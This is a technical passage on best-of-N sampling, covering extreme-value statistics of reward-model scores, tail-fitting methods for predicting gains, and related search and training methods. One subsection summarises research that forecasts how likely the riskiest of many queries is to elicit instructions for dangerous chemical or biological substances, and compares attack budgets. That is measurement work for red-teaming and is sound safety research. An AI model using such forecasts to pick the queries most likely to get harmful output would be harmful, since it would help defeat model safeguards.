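*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) plots the rescaled maximum against the Gumbel distribution and reports good agreement from N = 32. The text refers to maximum rewards, but according to the caption, each of the 10,000 trials used random draws from a normal distribution. The plot therefore confirms that the limit works reasonably well for Gaussian data at moderate N, but it is not evidence that real rewards have Gaussian tails, because it includes no reward-model scores.

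Faria and Smith also extend the formula to a mixture of two Gaussians. They use only the component with the larger standard deviation and replace N with the number of responses expected from it. In the earlier mixture example, 10% of responses came from a component with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. At N = 4096, about 410 responses are expected from this component, so the rule gives −1 + 2c_410 = 4.95, close to the true V_N of 4.96. At N = 128, the rule gives 2.32 instead of 2.93, even with exact constants, because the highest-reward response often comes from the other component.

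### The spread of the winning score

For Gaussian rewards, the standard deviation of the winning score across runs is also a constant times σ. The Gumbel approximation to this constant is π/√6 (about 1.283) divided by √(2 log N).

| N | Mean above μ, in σ | Standard deviation, in σ | Gumbel approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 0.543 | 0.545 |
| 128 | 2.595 | 0.419 | 0.412 |
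| 1024 | 3.248 | 0.351 | 0.344 |

At N = 128, 90% of winning scores lie between 1.99σ and 3.35σ above the mean reward. Their average, 2.59σ above the mean, is closer to the lower limit because the distribution of the maximum has a longer tail towards high scores.

This spread limits how much one run reveals about V_N. The winner of a single run of 128 responses estimates V_128 with a standard error of 0.42σ. If the rewards are Gaussian, a better estimate comes from using all 128 scores to estimate μ and σ. The standard error of the estimated μ + c_N σ is then approximately

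σ √((1 + c_N²/2)/m)

for m responses, or 0.18σ for m = 128. Matching that precision with winning scores alone would take about five runs of 128 responses. The formula can also use fewer responses than N, although with m = 16 its standard error is about 0.52σ.

### Reward gain and KL divergence

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the policy is log N − (N − 1)/N when no two responses tie, as the previous section derived. For Gaussian rewards, both the divergence and the gain V_N − μ = c_N σ are now known, so it is possible to compare them directly. For large N, the divergence is close to log N and c_N is close to √(2 log N), so the gain grows roughly as

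V_N − μ ≈ σ √(2 · KL).

| N | KL | √(2 · KL) | c_N | c_N as a share of √(2 · KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.622 | 0.564 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.128 | 1.029 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.916 | 1.766 | 92% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2.778 | 2.595 | 93% |
| 1024 | 5.93 | 3.445 | 3.248 | 94% |
| 4096 | 7.32 | 3.826 | 3.626 | 95% |

The approximation is much better than √(2 log N) because it subtracts (N − 1)/N from log N. At N = 128, its error is 7%, compared with 20% for √(2 log N). It also implies that doubling the gain requires roughly four times the divergence, and so something like the fourth power of N. Starting from 16 responses, doubling the gain takes about 2,900 responses.

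When rewards are Gaussian, σ√(2 · KL) is also the largest gain any policy can achieve at a given KL divergence. The policy that achieves it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This policy maximizes mean reward minus β times the KL divergence. Faria and Smith show that, for Gaussian rewards, this reweighting raises the mean by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ√(2 · KL).

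Best-of-128 therefore achieves 93% of the best possible gain for its divergence. Its scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.42σ, compared with σ for the reweighted policy.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves a similar limit for a wider class of rewards. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if

log E[e^(λ(R − μ))] ≤ λ²s²/2 for every λ.

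A Gaussian reward satisfies this with s = σ, and every bounded reward satisfies it for some s. The proof starts from a general inequality for the KL divergence. For any new policy and any λ > 0, λ times the gain in mean reward is at most the divergence plus log E[e^(λ(R − μ))], where the expectation is over the original policy. With the sub-Gaussian condition,

gain ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2.

Choosing the best λ gives gain ≤ s√(2 · KL). For best-of-N this becomes

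V_N − μ ≤ s √(2(log N − (N − 1)/N)).

The limit applies to reinforcement learning as well as to best-of-N, and no algorithm can exceed it at the same divergence. The only way to raise it is to start from a policy whose rewards have a heavier upper tail. For sub-gamma rewards, a class that includes exponential tails, the paper's limit has an extra term proportional to the divergence itself. For exponential rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the gain at N = 128 is 4.43, which exceeds the Gaussian limit of √(2 · KL) = 2.78, and for large N the gain is close to KL + 0.58.

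The sub-Gaussian result is only an upper bound, so it does not imply that the gain keeps growing. Uniform rewards are sub-Gaussian, but their gain levels off at 1.73 standard deviations. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves a lower bound proportional to √(log N) by also assuming that the upper tail is at least as heavy as a Gaussian's. The paper notes that in earlier experiments, reward-model scores rose roughly as √KL for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Gaussian rewards would produce this pattern in best-of-N, but other distributions could produce a similar one over a limited range of N.

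The parameter s can also be much larger than the standard deviation. Policy B in the first section, which scores 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 3, has a standard deviation of 1.53, but its smallest valid s is about 2.74. At N = 128 its gain is 6.64, which is below the correct limit of 7.60 but above the limit of 4.24 obtained by using the standard deviation in place of s.

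## Whether real reward scores have Gaussian upper tails

No language model has exactly Gaussian rewards, but the formula V_N = μ + c_N σ can still be accurate if the distribution is close enough to Gaussian at the ranks that winners come from. At N = 256, the winner almost always comes from the top 20% of responses, and 92% of the time it comes from the top 1%. The rest of the distribution can have almost any shape. If only the upper tail is Gaussian, μ and σ are the parameters of the Gaussian that matches the tail, not the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards.

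### Fits to the top fifth of the scores

The usual check is a quantile plot. It plots each score against the value that a standard normal distribution has at the same rank. Gaussian scores fall on a straight line with intercept μ and slope σ. R² measures how close the points are to a line, and equals 1 for a perfect fit.

Li and colleagues made such plots in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, complete two of its own partial responses to a problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, 5,000 times each. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the completions. A Gaussian fitted to all the scores had an R² of 0.985 for one partial response and 0.971 for the other. A truncated Gaussian fitted only to the top 20% had an R² of 0.996 and 0.999, respectively.

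These two tails are hard to reconcile with an exponential distribution. A perfectly exponential tail, plotted against Gaussian quantiles over the whole top 20%, would have an R² of about 0.976. But the paper presents the two cases as representative examples, not as a random sample. It also shows histograms for nine more partial responses to randomly chosen AIME problems, each with a Gaussian curve fitted to the top 20%. The bodies of these distributions are skewed or have several peaks, but the curves appear to fit the tails well. The paper gives no R² for these nine, and a histogram shows little about the few highest scores.

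In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li and colleagues tested many more prompts with fewer responses each. They used 500 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for chat models, and fitted a line to each prompt's quantile plot between the 80th and 99th percentiles. They did this for the original 1B model and for three versions trained with GRPO, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA) and Prefix-TEA. TEA is a rule derived from the Gaussian-tail model, and Prefix-TEA is a variant of it.

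| R² across prompts | Before training | GRPO | TEA | Prefix-TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Mean | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 10th percentile | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| Share of prompts at 0.95 or above | 82.0% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.8% |

Training hardly changed the fit, which matters for any method that relies on the Gaussian model throughout a training run.

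### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Sorted scores and Gaussian quantiles both increase, so they are usually highly correlated, whatever distribution the scores come from. The table gives the R² for several exact distributions, computed with one point at each percentile from the 80th to the 99th and no sampling error.

| True distribution | R² against Gaussian quantiles |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.000 |
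| Exponential | 0.991 |
| Power law, κ = 3 | 0.941 |
| Uniform | 0.924 |

An exponential tail would easily pass a threshold of 0.95, although its expected maximum grows like log N instead of the Gaussian's √(log N). Even the uniform distribution, whose expected maximum levels off, scores above 0.92.

Sampling error also makes the comparison less reliable. The held-out evaluation used 256 responses per prompt, so only about 51 scores fall in the top 20%. By a rough calculation, 256 draws from an exact Gaussian would average an R² of about 0.98 over this range, and 256 draws from an exponential about 0.96. The measured means of 0.962 to 0.966 therefore don't favour a Gaussian tail over an exponential one. A minority of prompts with irregular scores could also have lowered the means, so the R² values can't show whether the tails are Gaussian.

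### The tail beyond the 99th percentile

The fits on UltraFeedback also stop at the 99th percentile, just before the scores that matter most for large N. Suppose a prompt's rewards are exactly Gaussian up to that percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and exponential beyond it, with the same density where the two parts meet. Above that point, the probability that a reward is more than z standard deviations above the mean is 0.01 × e^(−2.67(z − 2.33)). The fit between the 80th and 99th percentiles would be perfect, but V_N would be higher than the Gaussian formula predicts.

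The last column replaces the exponential with a power law in z, again matching the density at the 99th percentile. Its exponent is 6.2.

| N | Gaussian throughout | Exponential beyond 99th percentile | Power law beyond 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.59 | 2.63 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 3.04 |
| 1024 | 3.25 | 3.42 | 3.80 |
| 4096 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 4.76 |

With the exponential tail, V_256 rises by 0.07 standard deviations, or about 2% of the gain over a single response, which is too little to matter for most purposes. At N = 4096, the error is 0.31 standard deviations with the exponential tail and 1.13 with the power law. A fit that stops at the 99th percentile can support predictions for a few hundred responses, but not for several thousand.

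### A check from the gains per doubling

The best-of-N scores in *What should post-training optimize?* allow a more direct test because they include the highest scores. If every prompt has a Gaussian upper tail, then for large enough N each doubling of N raises the average V_N by (c_2N − c_N) times the average σ, so dividing the measured gain by c_2N − c_N should give the same σ at every doubling. With exponential tails, the gain per doubling would stay constant, and the σ calculated this way would be about 31% higher for the doubling from 128 to 256 than for the doubling from 16 to 32.

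The table shows the results of this calculation for the published scores on 250 held-out prompts. The first column of results is an average over ten trained versions of the 1B model. Each of the other columns covers a single model: Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B trained with TEA. Qwen3-4B comes from a different model family.

| Doubling of N | Implied σ, ten 1B models | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 4B, GRPO | Qwen3 4B, TEA |
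|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 16 to 32 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 32 to 64 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 64 to 128 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 128 to 256 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For the 1B models, the implied σ falls at first, then stays close to 4.6 from N = 16 onward, as expected if the scores have a non-Gaussian body and a Gaussian upper tail. A single Gaussian fits the Llama 8B scores at every N.

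The results are also evidence against an exponential tail that begins only at the 99th percentile. With σ near 4.65, the average score would rise by about 1.2 points from N = 128 to N = 256 with such a tail, compared with 1.08 for a Gaussian tail. The ten models gained 1.06 on average. Li and colleagues also evaluated six models with 512 responses per prompt, and these gained 0.98 on average from N = 256 to N = 512. The predicted gain is 1.01 for a Gaussian tail and again about 1.2 for the exponential tail.

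Qwen3-4B trained with TEA is an exception. Its implied σ falls from 4.7 to 3.3 as N increases, so its upper tail is lighter than Gaussian. A Gaussian extrapolation from the gain between N = 8 and N = 16 predicts a score of 26.9 at N = 256, but the measured score was 26.2. The 500-prompt quantile fits were stable before and after training, but they cover only the 1B model, so this stability may not hold for other models.

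This test has a limitation of its own. It uses averages over prompts, and prompts with heavier tails could offset prompts with lighter ones.

### Tests of the whole distribution

Yano and colleagues instead asked which standard family of distributions best describes all the scores on a problem. They took a dataset with 10,000 responses per problem and scored the responses with six reward models. They fitted distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, treating correct and incorrect answers separately. They checked the fits with the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the gap between the observed and fitted distributions, with extra weight on both ends. A problem passes if the test does not reject the fitted family.

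The table shows the percentage of problems that passed for two Skywork reward models, built on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

| Family | Upper tail | 1.7B, correct | 1.7B, incorrect | 8B, correct | 8B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gaussian | 45% | 23% | 41% | 9% |
| Skew-normal | Gaussian rate | 65% | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| Student's t | Power law | 44% | 27% | 42% | 9% |
| Logistic | Exponential | 38% | 13% | 31% | 2% |
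| Laplace | Exponential | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |

The ordinary Gaussian fails on most problems, so fitting one to all the scores would often be a mistake. The failures appear to come mainly from asymmetry rather than heavy tails. The skew-normal distribution, which adds skewness to a Gaussian, passes much more often, while Student's t, which allows heavier tails but no skewness, does little or no better than the Gaussian. For these two reward models, a skewed Student's t also passed less often than the skew-normal.

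This is only indirect evidence about the upper tail, because a family can fail the test by fitting badly anywhere in the distribution. The pass rates also depend on sample size. The published likelihoods and information criteria imply that a typical test on incorrect answers used about 300 scores. A test on all 10,000 would detect much smaller departures, so every family would probably pass less often.

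### Claims of heavy tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report that tail heaviness varies widely between prompts. This may sound like evidence against the Gaussian model, but they use "heavy" in an unusual sense. They first rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and then model the gap between a reward and the ceiling:

P(1 − R ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/h).

When the index h (κ in the paper) is large, many responses score close to the ceiling, which the paper calls a heavy tail. The typical gap between the best of N responses and the ceiling is N^(−h), so with a large h the expected maximum approaches the ceiling quickly and then has little room left to grow. "Heavy tail" usually means a power-law tail on an unbounded scale, where the expected maximum keeps growing as N increases.

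Hsu and colleagues estimate h with the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of a ratio over the top K responses. For each response, the ratio is the gap at rank K + 1 divided by the gap at that response's rank. They scored N = 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and set K to √N, which is 32.

The estimate depends on where the ceiling is as well as on the shape of the tail. Exactly Gaussian rewards would give an h of about 0.10 if the ceiling were six standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.23 if it were four. Two prompts with the same Gaussian shape can therefore give quite different estimates if one has a higher mean. The estimator is also noisy, with a relative standard error of about 18% for K = 32, and Hsu and colleagues warn that it can give misleading results when scores have several peaks. The variation they found is a good reason to estimate tails separately for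 each prompt, but it does not show that raw scores have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

An earlier study, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), tested whether reward model scores have heavy tails in the usual sense and found them consistent with light tails. Light tails include exponential tails, so this is evidence against power laws but not evidence for a Gaussian in particular.

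### Why the fit must be made per prompt

Scores pooled over many prompts can have heavy tails even if the scores on each prompt are exactly Gaussian. Suppose the scores have mean 0 on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. The pooled scores then have a standard deviation of 2.24, and about 0.63% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, nearly five times the Gaussian share of 0.13%. Almost all of these high scores come from the prompts with the wider spread.

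If scores are Gaussian for each prompt with the same mean, but their variance follows an exponential distribution across prompts, the pooled scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. A plot of the pooled scores could then lead a developer to reject the Gaussian model even though it is correct for every prompt.

Pooling also gives the wrong value for best-of-N, because best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. In the example with two groups, the average V_128 over prompts is 2.59 × 2 = 5.19. A single Gaussian fitted to the pooled scores predicts 5.80, and the true expected maximum of 128 pooled scores is about 7.0.

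Differences in mean reward do not necessarily produce heavy tails. In a theoretical example from Li and colleagues, a model first writes the opening of a response and then completes it. If the rewards for completions of each opening are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ_1, and the mean rewards of the openings are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_0, then the rewards for the whole prompt are also Gaussian, with the larger variance σ_0² + σ_1².

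The same example matters for their quantile plots for the AIME problem, because those 5,000 scores came from completions of one fixed opening (the first 100 tokens of a response). Ordinary best-of-N starts from the prompt and mixes many openings. If the spread of rewards differs between openings, rewards for the prompt as a whole can have a heavier tail than rewards for any single opening. The UltraFeedback fits are therefore more relevant to ordinary best-of-N, even though each uses far fewer scores.

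### Scores that cannot have a Gaussian tail

For some kinds of score, the Gaussian model fails by construction, and no test is needed:

- **Pass/fail scores.** With only two possible values, there is no tail to fit. Li and colleagues leave such rewards to future work.
- **Coarse grades.** Suppose a judge gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The Gaussian formula predicts V_128 = 10.1, which is above the highest possible grade. Once several responses receive the top grade, additional samples cannot improve the score.
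- **Capped scores.** Clipping rewards at a maximum, or squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 with a logistic function, forces V_N to level off. The formula may still work at small N if the best responses are far below the cap.
- **Scores with a bonus.** Adding a fixed amount for a correct answer or the right format can split the scores into two clusters. If the bonus is rare, a small sample may contain no response from the upper cluster.

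A logistic transformation preserves the order of the scores, so the same response still has the highest score, but it changes V_N and the shape of the tail. When the reward model's raw output is available, it is usually the better scale for trying a Gaussian fit.

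## Predicting best-of-N from a small sample by fitting the tail

If a prompt's rewards have a Gaussian upper tail, a few dozen scored responses can be enough to estimate the μ and σ of the Gaussian that matches the tail, and so predict V_N for a much larger N. The mean of the top scores overestimates μ, and their standard deviation underestimates σ. Li and colleagues correct for both effects in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*.

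### The algorithm

1. Sample m responses, score them and keep the top share α.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these scores, the tail mean and tail standard deviation.
3. Compute three constants that depend only on α: z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), λ = φ(z)/α and δ = 1 + zλ − λ². A standard normal variable exceeds z with probability α. When it does, its mean is λ and its variance is δ.
4. Estimate σ as the tail standard deviation divided by √δ, and μ as the tail mean minus λσ.
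5. Predict V_N = μ + c_N σ.

For the top quarter, z = 0.674, λ = 1.271 and √δ = 0.492. Suppose the top quarter of a sample has mean 10 and standard deviation 1.5. Then σ = 1.5/0.492 = 3.05 and μ = 10 − 1.271 × 3.05 = 6.12, so the predicted expected maximum of 128 responses is 6.12 + 2.595 × 3.05 = 14.0.

Substituting step 4 into step 5 removes μ and σ from the formula:

V_N ≈ tail mean + c̃_N × tail standard deviation, where c̃_N = (c_N − λ)/√δ.

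The tail mean lies λ standard deviations above μ, which leaves a distance of c_N − λ. Dividing this by √δ converts it into tail standard deviations and gives c̃_N. In the example, c̃_128 = 2.69, and 10 + 2.69 × 1.5 again gives 14.0. Li and colleagues use this second form in *What should post-training optimize?* because they can estimate both tail statistics directly during training.

| N | c̃_N, top quarter | Prediction in the example |
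|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.49 | 9.26 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 11.51 |
| 128 | 2.69 | 14.04 |
| 1024 | 4.02 | 16.03 |
| 4096 | 4.79 | 17.19 |

For the top quarter, c̃_N is negative up to N = 6. This is correct for a true Gaussian, since the best of four responses, for example, averages less than the mean of the top quarter. But if only the tail is Gaussian, the formula is unreliable at such small N. With four responses, there is a 32% chance that none comes from the top quarter, in which case the best one comes from a part of the distribution that the fit did not use. That chance falls to 10% at N = 8 and 1% at N = 16. At N = 1 the formula returns μ, here 6.12, which can be far from the actual mean reward.

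### Error when the tail is exactly Gaussian

The algorithm fits the top α share of the rewards, but the theory assumes that the top 2α share is Gaussian. For a fit to the top quarter, the top half must be Gaussian. This margin allows for error in the estimated cut-off, so that if the estimate is slightly too low, the scores above it are still in the Gaussian region.

Even with perfect knowledge of the tail, μ + c_N σ differs slightly from V_N because the lower part of the distribution can have any shape. Let F be the true distribution function and G that of the fitted Gaussian. Then

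V_N − (μ + c_N σ) = ∫ (G(r)^N − F(r)^N) dr.

The two functions agree throughout the top 2α share of rewards, so only lower rewards contribute to the error. Both functions are at most 1 − 2α there, so the error is at most a constant times (1 − 2α)^N. For α = 0.25, (1 − 2α)^N is about 0.06 at N = 4 and 0.000015 at N = 16.

The larger error comes from having only m scores. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, it is at most

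C √(log N · log(1/p)/m),

provided m is at least some multiple of log(1/p). The proof follows the algorithm. The estimated cut-off, tail mean and tail standard deviation each have errors of order 1/√m, and so do the resulting μ and σ. The prediction multiplies the error in σ by c_N, which is at most √(2 log N). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many responses, while moving the target from N = 128 to N = 4096 raises the bound by only 31%. The proof leaves the constant C unspecified, so the theorem gives a rate and not a margin of error for a particular sample.

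### Error when it is not

Neither bound applies if the tail has another shape. The estimate then converges to the wrong value as the number of responses grows. The table shows this for three of the distributions from the section on growth rates, assuming an unlimited number of scores. Each entry is a gain over the mean, in standard deviations of the whole distribution.

| Rewards | N | True gain | Gaussian fitted to top quarter | Gaussian fitted to all scores |
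|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Uniform | 128 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 2.59 |
| Uniform | 4096 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Exponential | 4 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Exponential | 128 | 4.43 | 4.08 | 2.59 |
| Exponential | 4096 | 7.90 | 6.18 | 3.63 |
| Power law, κ = 3 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| Power law, κ = 3 | 128 | 6.15 | 5.29 | 2.59 |
| Power law, κ = 3 | 4096 | 23.29 | 8.62 | 3.63 |

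At N = 128, the tail fit is much closer than the fit to all scores for all three distributions, and for exponential rewards it is only 8% too low. So the method works over a moderate range of N even when the assumed tail shape is moderately wrong. At N = 4096, the tail fit fails badly for the power law, and for uniform rewards it predicts a score above the highest possible one. At N = 4, the fit to all scores is better for all three distributions.

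### Sampling error with 16 scores in the tail

With m = 64 and α = 0.25, the estimates rest on 16 scores. For a Gaussian tail, the standard deviation of 16 such scores has a standard error of about 24%, or 0.36 points on the example's tail standard deviation of 1.5. The formula multiplies this error by c̃_N, which gives 0.96 points at N = 128 and 1.43 at N = 1024. The estimated tail mean also has error, which tends to be in the same direction, so the total standard error at N = 128 is about 1.25 points on a prediction of 14.0.

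The gain in V_N from increasing N is easier to predict than V_N itself. Doubling N from 128 to 256 adds (c̃_256 − c̃_128) tail standard deviations, or 0.71 points here. The tail mean cancels, and the standard error is 24% of the gain, or about 0.17 points. A developer can estimate what more responses would add even when V_N is uncertain by more than a point. Averaging over 250 similar prompts reduces the random error in V_N to about 0.08 points, but it doesn't remove error that comes from the tail's shape.

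A smaller α makes the Gaussian assumption easier to satisfy but leaves fewer scores to fit. Hsu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the Hill estimator, where using few top scores increases the variance and using many brings in scores from the body of the distribution. The next table shows how much precision a smaller α loses when the rewards are Gaussian, with m = 64 and N = 128. The standard errors are large-sample approximations, which are rough for six scores.

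| Share fitted | Scores used | c̃_128 | Standard error of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 2.59 | 0.26σ |
| Top half | 32 | 2.98 | 0.34σ |
| Top quarter | 16 | 2.69 | 0.41σ |
| Top tenth | 6 | 2.04 | 0.49σ |

Fitting only the top quarter reduces precision as much as discarding about 60% of the sample. This loss of precision is worthwhile if the body of the distribution would otherwise distort the fit, which is common for real reward models.

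### Estimates that do not assume a Gaussian tail

The simplest alternative is to use the highest of the m scores as the estimate, but for Gaussian rewards the best of 64 responses is on average 0.25σ below V_128 and 0.90σ below V_1024. Its standard deviation is about 0.45σ, so it is also no more precise than the tail fit.

If the sample contains at least N responses, averaging the maximum over every possible group of N responses gives an unbiased estimate of V_N without any assumption about the distribution. For the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 and N = 2, the six pairs have maxima 2, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 6, so the estimate of V_2 is 4.33. The groups don't have to be listed, because a formula gives the number of groups in which each response would win. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this kind of average to estimate the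 quality of the winning response, and they reuse one pool of responses for every candidate N. The method cannot extrapolate to an N larger than the pool, because a pool of 64 responses contains no group of 128.

A kernel density estimate is a compromise between the two approaches. It replaces each observed score with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves together, so it can follow distributions that are skewed or have several peaks. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025; later renamed AdaBoN) uses it to decide which prompts should receive more responses. In the paper's experiments, the budget averages 120 responses per prompt, and the first 90 are used for the estimate. Allocating responses with the kernel estimate mostly did better than using a Gaussian or skew-normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The paper did not fit these distributions to the tail alone, so the result is not evidence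 against the tail method.

Li and colleagues object that kernel estimates extrapolate poorly beyond the observed scores. Far above the highest observed score, the estimate consists almost entirely of the bell curve centered on that score. The predicted maximum therefore grows as if the rewards had the standard deviation of one kernel, which a common rule sets at about 0.4σ for 90 scores. This poor extrapolation matters little when the remaining budget is a few dozen responses per prompt, as in AdaBoN, but it would matter a great deal for predicting V_4096.

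### Forecasting rare behaviours across queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses tail extrapolation to predict a maximum over queries to a model, rather than over responses to one prompt. From a test on a few hundred queries, it estimates how likely the most dangerous of many thousands of queries is to produce a harmful output.

For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the probability that an output shows the behaviour in question. They convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They assume that the upper tail of ψ is exponential, so the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast for n queries, they solve log(1/n) = aψ + b for the score that one query in n exceeds, then convert that score back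 to a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

The main tests used queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to limit the computation needed. Their baseline fits a Gaussian to all the scores ψ.

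| Result for the riskiest query | Gumbel tail | Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, so a single forecast can be badly wrong. The Gumbel-tail method had a larger advantage over the Gaussian baseline when forecasting the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold. Its average error there was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the Gaussian.

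These results support fitting the tail instead of the whole distribution, but they don't show which tail shape is best. The two methods differ in both the scores they use and the shape they assume, and the study includes no Gaussian fitted to the top ten scores. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too high more often than too low, and in a related experiment the overestimate grew as the extrapolation got longer. A tail somewhat lighter than exponential would produce this pattern, though other causes could too.

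### Sharing samples among prompts

The predictions can help divide a fixed number of responses among several prompts. Li and colleagues propose dividing a small part of the total equally among the prompts, fitting each prompt's tail, and then choosing the numbers n_i that maximise the weighted sum of predicted V_(n_i) values. Each further response to a prompt adds less to this sum than the last, so the best division can be found by repeatedly assigning the next response to the prompt where it would add the most.

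For example, suppose two prompts have Gaussian rewards with σ = 1 and σ = 3, and the budget is 64 responses. An equal split gives gains of 2.07 and 6.21, a total of 8.28. Giving 16 responses to the first prompt and 48 to the second gives 1.77 and 6.70, a total of 8.47. The improvement is only 2% because c_N changes slowly with N. It would be larger only if the prompts differed more or if scores on some prompts had already reached a ceiling.

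Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on a similar decision, whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in most settings. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

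The fitted distribution can also indicate when to stop sampling. Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores on a problem and treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the lower-mean component has the larger spread, their turning-point formula gives a rough estimate of the N at which incorrect answers start to get the top score.

### Scaling-Law Guided search

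Scaling-Law Guided (SLG) search, which Li and colleagues introduce in the same paper as the tail fit, looks for a promising opening and spends most of the remaining budget on completing it:

1. Generate K openings, such as the first 100 tokens of a response.
2. Complete each opening m times and score the completions.
3. Predict V_N for each opening with the tail-fitting algorithm.
4. Spend the remaining N − Km responses on the opening with the highest prediction.
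5. Return the highest-scoring response from any stage.

In the earlier all-Gaussian example, the mean rewards of openings have standard deviation σ_0, and rewards within each opening have standard deviation σ_1. The gain from best-of-N is then roughly √(σ_0² + σ_1²) · √(2 log N). A search that could identify the best of N openings with no extra compute, and then take the best of N completions, would gain roughly (σ_0 + σ_1) · √(2 log N), which is 41% more if the two standard deviations are equal.

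SLG search has to use part of its budget to gather information. Li and colleagues prove that with a budget of N it does at least as well as this ideal search with a budget of N/2m, minus an error proportional to (log N)/√m. If m grows like (log N)³, the gap to the ideal search at the same budget shrinks to zero as N increases. In the Gaussian case with equal standard deviations, they also prove that for large enough N, SLG search matches best-of-N with a budget of N^1.125. At N = 1000 that budget would be about 2,400 responses, though the proof does not establish that 1000 is large enough.

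They tested the search on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SLG search achieved a higher total reward than best-of-N in every setting, for budgets from 100 to 1,000 responses per problem. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because the paper's text gives two different totals for best-of-1000 with the Qwen model on AIME 2024, 247.1 and 337.9.

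A separate experiment compared the tail prediction with a simpler rule that picks the opening with the highest mean reward. With the Llama model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and N = 500, the tail rule reached a total reward of 91.2 and the mean rule 61.5, a difference of about one point per problem. If all openings had Gaussian rewards with the same spread, the opening with the highest mean would also have the highest expected maximum, and the mean rule would find it more reliably because its estimates are less noisy. The large difference suggests that openings vary in spread or in the shape of their upper tails. It does not show that the Gaussian formula is necessary, because a rule based on the tail mean or the best observed completion might do as well.

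The fits in these experiments also used very few scores. Only the top tenth of each sample was fitted, which is two scores out of 20 at N = 100 and six or seven out of 65 at N = 1000. By the same approximation as before, the standard error at N = 1000 is about 0.7σ per opening. Such estimates would be too noisy for reporting V_N, but the search uses them only to rank the openings, and it keeps the best response found so far even after a wrong choice. Before fitting any tails, the search also sampled m complete responses and kept the openings of the K best. This step is outside the main algorithm, and part of the search's advantage may come from it.

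## Training for best-of-N without a distributional assumption

V_N has an exact gradient for any reward distribution. This gradient weights each response by how much it is expected to raise its group's maximum reward. With m responses per prompt, a training run can compute an unbiased estimate of the best-of-k gradient for any k up to m.

### The gradient of V_N

The probability of drawing N particular responses is the product of their separate probabilities. Differentiating the average maximum therefore gives

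∇V_N = E[ max(R_1, …, R_N) · Σ ∇ log π(y_i) ].

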